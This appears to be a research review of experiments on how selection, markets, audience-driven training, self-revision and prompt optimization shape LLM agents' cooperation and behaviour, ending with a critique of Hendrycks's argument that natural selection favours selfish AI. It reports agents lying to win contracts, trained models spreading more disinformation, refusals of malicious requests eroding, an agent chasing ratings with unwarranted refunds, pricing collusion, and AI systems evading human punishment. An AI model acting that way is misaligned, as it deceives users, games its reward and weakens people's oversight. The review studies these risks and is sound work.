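With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average holdings rose over the generations, but only three of the five runs produced lasting cooperation. In those three, the first generation gave away an average of 50% to 54% of its holdings, and in the other two it gave away 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspected that cooperation must pass some threshold to get started, as Tit for Tat must among defectors, but five runs are too few to establish this. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, holdings fell slightly in all five runs. With Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, they rose in several runs and then crashed.

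In another version, donors could punish recipients by spending units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude agents did this in fewer than one in a thousand encounters and ended up with more units than they had without the option. Gemini agents did it in 14% of encounters and ended up with fewer.

Selection may not have caused the rise in cooperation among the Claude agents, because new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from. New GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If agents gave 40% on average at first and newcomers always gave 4 percentage points more than the survivors, average giving would rise by 2 points a generation and reach 58% by the tenth, even if the survivors were picked at random. There was also some sign of selection, because in six generations of the best Claude run the survivors had been more generous than the agents that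 dropped out. The design can't separate the two effects. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out this problem and adds a neutral condition, without selection, to its own experiment.

### Strategies written in advance

When language models choose one move at a time, they can make elementary mistakes, such as failing to detect that a partner is copying them. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) therefore had models write complete strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Zúñiga Bolívar (May 2026) repeated their experiment with four newer models.

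Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and turned them into code, though one of the two Google models may have done the coding for both. The strategies played each other in 1,000-round matches with Axelrod's payoffs. Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated populations of 12 agents, each with one of the three attitudes. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to produce copies, which replaced other agents until only one attitude remained. The table gives the share of 500 runs in which the aggressive attitude took over. In the runs with mistakes, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

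| Model | 4 of 12 aggressive at first | The same, with mistakes | 8 of 12 aggressive at first | The same, with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| If payoffs had no effect | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Selection worked against aggression in every case, though only slightly in some of the runs with mistakes. We would expect this from Axelrod's tournaments. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned about 1 point a round against every type of partner, while its cooperative strategies earned 3 points a round with each other. A game of 1,000 rounds without mistakes is also close to ideal for reciprocity.

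The experiment shows how well the models' aggressive strategies performed. It doesn't show how often the models would choose to be aggressive, because the prompts told them which attitude to adopt. The aggressive strategies performed better when the models criticized and rewrote their own work. Claude's earned 91% as much as its cooperative strategies after this change, up from 61%. When they started as a third of the population, they took over in 23% of runs, up from 2%.

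Zúñiga Bolívar emphasizes that the cooperative attitude won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. This count is weaker evidence than the low rate of aggressive takeovers, because neutral strategies usually cooperated too, and the cooperative and neutral attitudes often finished nearly level. One of the two exceptions depended on four runs out of 500.

Differences between companies are harder to interpret. Across all prompts and starting conditions, the two Gemini models produced the most aggressive takeovers and GPT-5.4 Mini the fewest. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran evolutionary tournaments in which the chance of another round varied, and collected 32,000 written explanations of the models' moves. According to Zúñiga Bolívar, they also found Google's models aggressive and OpenAI's cooperative. But an OpenAI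 model had been the least cooperative in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, so the company that made a model doesn't reliably predict how cooperative it will be across games and model generations.

Coding skill might also explain some of these differences, since each company's own model translated its strategies into code. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, August 2026) removed this problem by having GPT-5.4 Mini translate the strategies of models from four Chinese laboratories. When aggressive strategies started as a third of the population, they took over in 1% of runs for Qwen3-Max and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Chinese and Western models both averaged 5%, so the laboratories differed more from each other than the two groups did. The cooperative attitude won most often in only six of twelve combinations, but in nine when a different model did the translating.

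### Large, anonymous groups

Reciprocity works less well in large groups than in pairs. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write 9,216 strategies for three group games. The models wrote half of the strategies under instructions to be selfish and half under instructions to help the group.

In one of the games, each player can keep a unit or put it into a pot, which the experimenters double and share equally among everyone. If all players contribute, each gets 2 units instead of 1. But in a group of four, a contributor gets back only half a unit from its own contribution, and in a group of 64, about 0.03. Players see only how many others contributed in the previous round. They can't punish a defector without also withdrawing help from everyone else.

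Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. With larger groups, most users ended up with selfish strategies and low payoffs. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether population size or the method of selection explains why cooperation did better in the two-player studies. The difference between the games is at least as likely an explanation, because Tit for Tat works mainly by reciprocating a particular partner's moves, which players can't do in a large anonymous group.

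### Contracts, mediators and reputations

Changing the rules can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several such changes in four social dilemmas. They told six models to maximize their own points and had them play in every possible combination.

The models played the games with and without additional rules, which were repeated play with the same partner, information about new partners' past moves, mediators and contracts. Without these rules, the newer models nearly always defected. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

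A mediator is a third party that players can choose to let act for them. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, it could promise to cooperate for both players if both use it, and to defect for a player who uses it alone. A player who uses this mediator never does worse than by defecting, and earns 2 instead of 0 if the other player uses it too.

A contract changes the payoffs directly. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects must pay 2 to the other player. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector earns −1 + 2 = 1, more than the 0 from mutual defection, where the payments cancel out. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. In the experiment, the models proposed their own mediators and contracts and voted on them.

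Tewolde and colleagues put the average payoffs into a table and applied the replicator equation to a population that began with equal shares of the six models. On the scale below, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Additional rule | Equal shares of all models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
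| Contract | 80% | 100% |
| Partner's own record | 32% | Not calculated |
| Partner's record and earlier partners' records | 23% | Not calculated |

Without additional rules, selection lowered payoffs because it removed the more cooperative models. With repeated play, mediators or contracts, it removed models that handled the rules badly, and cooperation became almost universal. Everyone defecting is still an equilibrium under all these rules, so this outcome was not inevitable.

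The models usually justified cooperation by the points they expected to earn, as their instructions would suggest. Agents therefore don't need to care about each other to cooperate under these rules, but somebody has to enforce the contracts and run the mediators. Contracts also have gaps. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* proves that if contracts can't distinguish between all the relevant circumstances, some loss of welfare remains that no common set of rules can eliminate. It argues for agents that also give weight to others' welfare.

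### A shared risk

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether models cooperate more when more is at stake. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, they keep their remaining units. If it falls short, a disaster destroys everyone's remaining units with a probability the players know in advance.

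An equal share of the target is 20 units, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody contributes and the risk is 10%, each player keeps 36 units on average, so the target isn't worth reaching. At a risk of 90%, each would keep only 4. The group should therefore reach the target when the risk is above 50% and contribute nothing when it is below that.

Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every level of risk above zero. A different set of four also contributed when there was no risk. The chance of losing everything might explain a contribution at 10% risk, but at zero risk contributing only lowers the player's payoff. The researchers then replaced words such as "disaster" with neutral ones, which made little difference by itself. Adding a statement that only the player's own final payoff mattered had a much larger effect. The table shows average contributions per player.

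| Model | No risk, original wording | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

When asked separately which choice had the higher payoff, the Claude, Gemini and GPT models mostly answered correctly at each level of risk. Under the original wording, they still contributed nearly the same amount regardless of the risk.

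Huynh and colleagues also simulated selection between the models, using payoffs from games in which two models shared a table. When the whole population was six agents at one table, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which typically gave 2 units a round and nothing in the last round. Suppose one such player sits with five who give their full share, and the risk is 90%. The pool reaches only 118. All six could have kept 20 units, but the player who held back keeps 22 × 0.1 = 2.2 on average and the others keep 2, so it still does better than everyone it competes with.

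At 90% risk, groups of the models that selection favoured in this way reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for groups of models picked at random. In a population of 30 agents that mixed at random, selection instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always gave exactly its share, at risks of 50% and 90%. This change in the favoured model occurred with as few as seven or eight agents. It fits the earlier result for the donation game, where defectors have a larger advantage in small populations. But the winners changed when selection was weak or when the researchers left out one of the models.

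### Programs that read each other's code

Software agents, unlike animals, can show each other exactly how they will decide. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described program equilibrium. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's code and then chooses the player's move. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

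A short program can produce cooperation in a single round:

```
def choose(my_code, other_code):
    if other_code == my_code:
        return "cooperate"
    else:
        return "defect"
```

If both players submit this program in the donation game, each earns 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection and earns at most 0, so neither has a reason to change. As in repeated games, the players could have very different final goals.

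The program also does well under selection. Against constant defectors it earns 0, as they do, but it earns 2 against a copy of itself, so it can spread from very small numbers. Once it is common, no rare alternative can invade, because only an identical program can get it to cooperate. Even constant cooperators, which can build up by chance among Tit for Tat players, earn −1 against it.

Its weakness is that it compares the text literally, so an extra blank line would make two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. Researchers have designed more flexible programs that cooperate if they can prove certain facts about the other program's behaviour.

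Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can play this way. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced all the informative names in the code with meaningless ones.

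They then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs for ten successive matches. Before each match, an agent could read its opponent's previous program, and during the match its program could read the opponent's current one. Some agents were told only to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The programs relied on reading the opponent's code mostly in the first match. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and came to resemble Tit for Tat.

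Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to calculate which type of agent would spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. These labels describe the agents' instructions, and the deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents in direct play. In the other game, the Coin Game, two players move around a grid and score a point for collecting a coin of their own colour, but lose two points when the other player takes one of theirs. The agents that maximized their payoff took over in this game whatever the starting mix.

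### A stable disposition or a familiar game

The Prisoner's Dilemma is one of the most discussed games, so a model's training data may include many descriptions of Tit for Tat as a good strategy. The model's cooperative play might come from a general tendency to cooperate or from memorizing the standard answer.

Some results suggest that the models were not relying only on memory. Zúñiga Bolívar also disguised the game as a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation. When the attitudes started with equal shares, the cooperative one still won most often for all four models. But aggressive takeovers became more common, rising from 2% to 24% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the wording mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also gave almost the same results as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had in the original study. This could equally mean that Anthropic's models have a stable disposition or that both models knew the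 same strategies.

Tewolde and colleagues found that models performed best in the Prisoner's Dilemma and suspected that the game's simplicity or its frequency in training text might explain this. In the experiments on reputation, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma tended to increase when further rounds became less likely, the opposite of what theory predicts. Across the games, models also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Models with a strong grasp of reciprocity would do neither. The cooperative agents lost in the Coin Game, which has no famous solution like that of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the Coin Game is also harder to program for.

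The shared-risk experiment is the hardest to reconcile with a stable concern for others, because contributions at zero risk helped nobody. Recall of a famous result doesn't explain these contributions well either. A habit of dividing a target equally would explain them, and Huynh and colleagues suggest this as one possibility. The sentence about payoffs almost eliminated the contributions in two models and greatly reduced them in a third, so if this is a disposition, users can easily override it. An unfamiliar game in which the standard advice loses points would be a better test of memory.

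### Agents that are copied and changed

In most of these studies, no agent changes during selection. The researchers measure how well each type does against the others and then calculate which types would spread. Because nobody rewrites the strategies, this avoids the problem in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, but it also prevents new strategies from appearing. Cooperation became almost universal among the six models in *CoopEval*, but a seventh might have exploited them. García and van Veelen proved that a series of new strategies can undermine cooperation in a repeated game.

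Other experiments let the agents' strategies evolve. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 agents based on GPT-4o played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on networks. Their strategies were prompts in English, French or Hindi, and these prompts multiplied and mutated over 100 generations. Cooperation lasted in all three languages and on every network, though its stability depended heavily on the network's structure.

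An experiment can let agents' strategies evolve while their goals stay fixed. Vallinder and Hughes, for example, told every agent in every generation to finish with as many units as possible, so selection could change how agents pursued that goal but not the goal itself. Experiments that evolve whole prompts can better test which goals survive, because a prompt can also tell an agent what to aim for. Luis Celiktemel and colleagues studied such prompts in 2026. According to Huynh and colleagues, the prompts collapsed into defection when selection acted on individual agents but remained prosocial when it acted on groups.

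## Experiments in which markets or audiences select AI agents

Researchers have also put language models into simulated markets, or in front of simulated audiences, and observed what success does to them. Much of this work describes the changes as evolution, but it covers four different processes:

1. Selection between agents: successful agents leave copies and unsuccessful ones disappear, although no individual agent changes.
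2. Training on a score: a developer adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that high-scoring answers become more likely.
3. Self-revision: an agent rewrites its own instructions or keeps notes on its past work.
4. Outside optimization: another model or program changes an agent's instructions to improve its results.

Selection between agents requires a population, whereas the other processes can change an agent that has no rivals. Willis and colleagues simulated imitation among users, which was a case of selection because it determined which assistants spread.

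### Selection in a simulated market

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Charlie Pilgrim and three colleagues isolated selection from the other processes. Each population had 20 agents, which all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work. In each of 25 rounds, every agent tried to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936).

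Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 a round for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, they paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, they paid no fine for errors but paid 1 unit for every token they wrote. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and AI companies usually charge by the token. An agent went bankrupt and left the population when its balance fell below zero. To replace it, the experimenters picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation".

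No agent could adapt to the market on purpose, because the agents had no information about the payments and no memory of earlier rounds, and the model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the market.

A third, neutral condition had no payments. Two randomly chosen agents disappeared in each round, and randomly chosen parents supplied the prompts for their replacements. The table shows averages over ten runs of each condition.

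| Condition | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 | Tokens per answer in round 1 | Tokens per answer in round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fine for errors** | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| **Charge per token** | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| **Neutral** | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Selection was strong because typical agents lost money quickly. With fines, an agent that is right 37% of the time loses 215 units a round on average and goes bankrupt in about five rounds, while one that is right 94% of the time gains 70. An agent that pays for 309 tokens loses 209 a round. The whole final population descended from one of the original 20 agents in eight of the ten runs with a charge per token, but in none of the neutral runs.

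The agents' prompts adapted to each market. Surviving prompts in the market with fines included lines such as "Double-check your calculations", and those in the market with a charge per token included "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word".

### Correlated traits

Neither market penalized correct answers. Accuracy collapsed in the second market because accuracy and token use are correlated traits, meaning that a shared cause makes them change together. A model that writes out its working uses more tokens and makes fewer mistakes. The correlation between the two traits was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and 0.78 in the neutral condition alone, so selection didn't create it.

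The Price equation shows how selection on one trait changes the other. If we treat each agent as a group of one, the first term of the equation gives the effect of selection on accuracy, a, as the covariance of fitness and accuracy. Suppose that fitness w starts from a constant K and falls by s for every token, so that w = K − st, where t is the number of tokens. Then

Cov(w, a) = −s × Cov(t, a)

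Agents that write more are more accurate, so the covariance on the right is positive and selection lowers accuracy, even though errors are free.

Most customers care about accuracy as well as price, but the experiment didn't include a market that charged for both errors and tokens. The final averages allow a rough estimate of what would happen in one. The careful agents from the first market used 283 more tokens per answer than the terse agents from the second, but their error rate was 84 percentage points lower. At 1 unit per token, the careful agents would do better if the fine for an error were above about 337 units (283 ÷ 0.84). A collapse like this one is therefore most likely where customers can't or don't check the answers.

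### Why the neutral condition matters

Accuracy rose by 57 percentage points in the market with fines, but selection probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because accuracy also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, where survival was random. Claude may tend to add advice about working carefully whenever it rewrites a prompt, which would raise accuracy without any selection. Vallinder and Hughes couldn't rule out a similar bias in their donor game.

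The rise in the neutral condition wasn't statistically significant after Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for making twelve comparisons, so chance could explain it. But with only ten runs, they couldn't rule out a real bias either. It is safer to compare the conditions with each other in the final round, when accuracy was 27 points higher with fines than in the neutral condition and 57 points lower with a charge per token. Token use was also lower with the charge. These three differences were statistically significant, but the slightly higher token use with fines was not.

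Selection clearly changed the agents' instructions and behaviour, but it is less clear whether their goals changed. If "Silence is mandatory" counts as a goal, it is a narrow one, like the human taste for sweet food. The agents didn't come to value money or survival, and they couldn't have acted on such values because they didn't know they had a balance or could go bankrupt. An experiment in which agents could see their balances would better test whether selection favours agents that care about them.

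The agents in the second market kept their own expenses low and gave their customers useless answers. The paper compares this to the selfish behaviour that the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has predicted, but points out that no agent was pursuing its own interest.

### Training on an audience's approval

Audiences can also influence a model through training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from real candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the more popular version. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

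They summarize the results as follows:

- Sales rose by 6.3%, with 14.0% more deceptive marketing.
- Vote share rose by 4.9%, with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric.
- Social media engagement rose by 7.5%, with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

The gains measure how far the trained model exceeded an even split against its original version, so a gain of 6.3% means it won 56.3% of the comparisons. The increases in deception are relative, and mostly from low levels. The sales and election figures also combine results from different training methods or models. The next table uses only the second method and keeps the models separate. GPT-4o judged which messages misrepresented products or contained disinformation.

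| Task and model | Comparisons won against the original | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales, Qwen** | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| **Sales, Llama** | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| **Elections, Qwen** | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| **Elections, Llama** | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| **Social media, Qwen** | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| **Social media, Llama** | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

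Deception increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The gain in persuasiveness was probably real, at least for sales, because human participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). But deception and success didn't always increase together. Llama's posts became more popular as their disinformation fell, and Qwen's pitches became more deceptive but hardly sold any better.

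Some of the falsehoods also look more like careless errors than persuasive tactics. One trained model gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the news article reported at least 78. Comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the increase comes from the audience's preferences rather than the training itself, as the neutral condition did for rewritten prompts.

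Training can weaken a model's safeguards even without an audience. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models that had trained themselves on coding problems of their own invention. All of them responded less safely to harmful requests after this training, although the practice problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. In the two models the researchers followed through 200 training steps, safety declined gradually. They suggest that safety training may be shallow and easily eroded. A short round of further safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

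Training changes a model's weights, so it could change the model's goals, but neither study shows that it did. A model that had come to want approval might write the same sales pitches as one that had only picked up a habit of exaggerating. Researchers could tell them apart by giving the trained models an audience that dislikes exaggeration. A model that wanted approval and understood its audience would become more accurate, while one with only the habit would keep exaggerating.

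### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), language models bid against each other for 50 imaginary contracts. In one, a clothing company needs an online shop within 14 days and can spend at most $5,000. One bidder is a junior developer who needs 21 days, and the other is a senior developer who charges at least $6,500. GPT-4o plays both the client, who sees only the bidders' claims, and an auditor, who compares those claims with the facts. After a session, one bidder reflects on the result and rewrites its own instructions once.

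When the original instructions didn't mention deception, the share of turns with a false claim rose from 48% to 63% after the revision, averaged over six models. But the models were already deceptive before the revision, when 88% of sessions contained at least one false claim, compared with 94% afterwards.

The average win rate rose from 6% to 37%, but this increase is hard to interpret. The client was instructed to name one of the two bidders as the winner, yet before the revision no model won more than 10% of contracts as the first bidder or 4% as the second.

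Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but they didn't test this, because their experiment had no population of deceptive bidders for a few honest ones to invade. The experiment also left out most of what makes honesty worthwhile in business. A session ended when the client chose a bidder, so nobody had to deliver the website on time, and a bidder who lied didn't lose future customers. Neither direct nor indirect reciprocity could protect honest bidders under these rules.

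The experiment is weak evidence about how well honest bidders would have done. In another version, the researchers advised agents not to lie, though the original instructions still allowed deception. Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract in a sample of ten scenarios, but the advised agents made false claims in about 40% of their turns. With the advice, Gemini and another model, Kimi K2, made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without it.

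The bidders' goal was to win the contract, both before and after they revised their instructions. Their written reflections suggest that they usually chose deception deliberately in order to win, so the revisions changed only how they pursued that goal.

Keeping notes can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through software problems for three rounds and write down general strategies. The agent refused 99.4% of requests to write malicious code without these notes, but only 54.4% with them. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so the notes must have caused the change. When the researchers told the agent to treat its notes as a reference and make its own decisions, refusals rose to 66.9%.

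In a simulated customer service job, another agent's behaviour was stable for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. The agent may have come to pursue ratings as an end in themselves, though they are useful only as a sign of good service. Or it may still have been trying to serve customers well and have drawn the wrong lesson from one good rating.

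### Optimization by an outside model

Another model can also revise an agent's instructions. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), two GPT-5.2 agents set prices for competing products. Each agent saw the other's prices but not its costs or profits, and the two couldn't exchange messages. After 30 rounds in each of four markets, another model read the records and rewrote a set of instructions that both agents shared, to raise total profit. It did this three times.

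The sellers charged more than the competitive price even before the revisions, and the revisions didn't significantly change their total profit. Prices became steadier, and each seller's profit moved closer to what it would have earned if one company had set both prices. The shift in profit was statistically significant after the third revision, but it was measured in only four markets. The sellers behaved similarly in four new markets.

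The revised instructions recommended keeping a stable discount relative to the competitor, avoiding identical prices and quickly abandoning unprofitable price rises. Tian interprets them as a form of coordination, although some of this would also be sensible advice for a seller who wasn't trying to collude.

Both sellers always had the same instructions, so the outside model had results only from cases where both followed the same advice. *Homo kantiensis* also chooses whatever would be best if everyone did it, which for two sellers means charging high prices at their customers' expense. Selection between sellers with different instructions might lower prices instead, because a seller that undercut a higher-priced rival could take its customers and be copied more. The sellers' instructions always included maximizing profit, so the revisions changed their tactics but not their goal.

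Optimization can make a system more dangerous without changing the model's instructions or goals. Shao and colleagues used a program called AFlow to search for the sequence of steps that solved the most coding problems. In the best sequence, the model wrote three answers and then combined them or chose one. The share of malicious requests it refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. In one case, the final step selected code that would contact an attacker's server over code that ran a harmless simulation.

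The model itself may have been as likely to refuse as before. If each of the three responses independently has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three are refusals only 4.8% of the time (0.363³). A final step that always picked an answer over a refusal would then produce a refusal rate close to the observed one. But a model often refuses the same request each time, which would make three refusals more likely than this calculation suggests, so the final step may not explain the whole decline.

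## Whether the biology carries over to AI systems

In the experiments on simulated markets, researchers set up a population of AI agents and the rules for which ones survived. Companies also copy some AI systems and abandon others, though nobody designed the industry as an experiment. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that these choices are enough for natural selection to shape AI, and that the outcome will probably be bad for people.

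### Hendrycks's argument

The argument's premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks supports the first premise with Lewontin's three conditions. AI agents will vary, because companies, armies and private users want different things from them. New systems will resemble old ones, because developers reuse code, data and training methods. Some agents will spread faster than others, because they are cheaper, more accurate or harder to get rid of. For example, people are more likely to keep a system that is tied into their daily operations than one they can easily switch off.

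People choose which systems to use, but Hendrycks thinks competition limits their choice. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agent has every option the first agent has, plus illegal ones, so he expects it to do better. Whether it does depends on how well it judges the risks. If an illegal shortcut earns 10 and the fine is 100, the shortcut pays only when the chance of being caught is below 10%. An agent that estimated the chance at 5% when it was 20% would take the shortcut and lose an average of 10 each time.

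Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent's own information to spread, often at the expense of others. For an AI system, this information could be its code or its design. Selfishness in this sense doesn't require intent. A lion that kills another male's cubs isn't trying to spread its genes, and an AI system that takes over someone's job can be selfish towards that person without knowing what a person is. Hendrycks also counts a system as selfish if it is generous to other AI systems but not to people.

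Hendrycks's conclusion therefore differs from Berglas's claim that selection leaves only agents whose goal is to exist. He separates selfishness from self-preservation and the pursuit of power, because an agent can sometimes spread its information better by giving resources to its offspring or dying for its relatives. His argument is about behaviour, and agents with many different final goals could behave selfishly in this sense. He agrees with Berglas that a system obsessed with paperclips would do badly against rivals without the obsession. But as the example of the patient stamp collectors shows, an obsessed system that can wait need not do badly.

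### Kinship and repeated dealings

Hendrycks accepts that natural selection often produces cooperation, but he argues that the mechanisms responsible would mostly help AI systems cooperate with each other and might turn them against people.

Kin selection favours helping when relatedness is greater than the harm to the helper divided by the benefit to the recipient. (Hendrycks states this inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it.) Exact copies of a program could have a relatedness of 1, so selection would favour any help that benefited the recipient more than it harmed the helper. But two systems can share most of their code and still be competitors. All the agents in Pilgrim's simulated market used the same model, yet selection acted on the differences between their prompts. The relatedness that matters here depends on whether a helper's partners are more likely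 than other agents to share its tendency to help. This may seldom be true of rival companies' systems.

Relatedness between AI systems and people is roughly zero, so a system that helps a person loses c no matter how much the person gains. Hendrycks points out that people are far more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and that we wouldn't want AI systems to treat us as we treat cows.

Direct reciprocity doesn't require kinship, so copies and rival systems can both return favours if they expect to meet again, remember what happened and recognize each other. Recognition may be harder than among animals, because a program that has cheated can come back under another name. AI systems and people can also trade favours, but Hendrycks expects this to last only while people have something useful to offer. He notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens because they get little from ravens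 in return.

### When people have less to offer

The condition for direct reciprocity, w > c/b, gives the amount people would need to offer an AI system in return for its help. Suppose a person plays Tit for Tat with a system that loses c = 1 each time it helps and gains b each time the person helps it. If w is the chance of another round, the system does better by always helping than by never helping when b is greater than 1/w.

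| System's gain from the person's help (b) | Chance of another round must exceed | Average number of rounds must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 6 |
| 1.05 | 0.95 | 21 |
| 1 or less | No chance is high enough | No number is enough |

The person's own gain doesn't appear in this condition. Even if the person gained 100 from each favour, a system that gained only 0.9 from the person's help would still do better by ending the exchange.

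People could keep the exchange going by accepting worse terms. Suppose the person helps in every round and the system helps only in every second round. If w is the chance of another round, the system does better by keeping to this arrangement when w + w² > 1/b. At b = 1.2, w has to exceed only 0.54, compared with 0.83 under equal exchange. Even at b = 0.9, where equal exchange always fails, a chance above 0.67 is enough. A person who gained 10 from each favour received and lost 1 from each favour given would also do better by continuing in both cases. But if b is 0.5 or less, the system has no reason to accept even these terms.

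A person's ability to harm the system also affects the result. If the person can credibly threaten to impose a loss of h in every round after the system stops helping, the condition becomes w > 1/(b + h). With b = 0.5 and h = 1, the threshold is 0.67. People who controlled the supply of electricity and computer chips might therefore remain worth cooperating with after their labour had lost its value. A capable system might respond by finding other suppliers or making itself harder to punish, which would lower b and h.

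Selection also depends on which systems receive the rewards. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) distinguishes human benefits that all AI lineages share from human responses that specifically reward aligned behaviour (behaviour that benefits people). Suppose there are ten lineages, and each one that helps people gives up 1 unit of computing power and leads people to provide 3 more. If all ten lineages share the extra power equally, a helpful lineage gets back only 0.3 units of the 3 it brings in, and always ends up with 1 unit less than an unhelpful one. If the helper receives all 3 units, it gains 2. When the benefits are shared, selection could therefore remove the lineages that help people, even if AI systems as a whole depend on people. The paper also finds that selection can favour a mixture of aligned and self-directed behaviour if the mixture grows faster in the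 long run than either alone.

### Reputation, networks and groups

Cooperation through reputation has the same thresholds as repeated play, with q, the chance of knowing a partner's reputation, in place of w. At b = 1.2, partners would have to recognize a cheat more than 83% of the time. AI systems might manage this among themselves, since they could share records almost instantly. People would find it harder if they couldn't check a system's work. Hendrycks points out that a system can spread by merely appearing useful, for example by telling users what they already believe. Its good reputation would then be no evidence that it helped them. Reputations among AI systems would protect people only if other systems refused to deal with one that had treated people badly, and each refusal could mean giving up a profitable trade.

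Hendrycks doesn't discuss networks, but they seem to offer little protection. In the simplest model, b/c has to exceed the number of neighbours. He expects an AI system could maintain relationships with thousands or even millions of others. With 1,000 neighbours, help would have to be worth more than 1,000 times what the helper gives up. The model also assumes that a neighbour's offspring fills each vacancy. A company replacing a failed system can choose the best one on the market, wherever it ran before, so clusters of cooperators might not last. Even if they did, people would benefit only if the cooperating systems also helped people.

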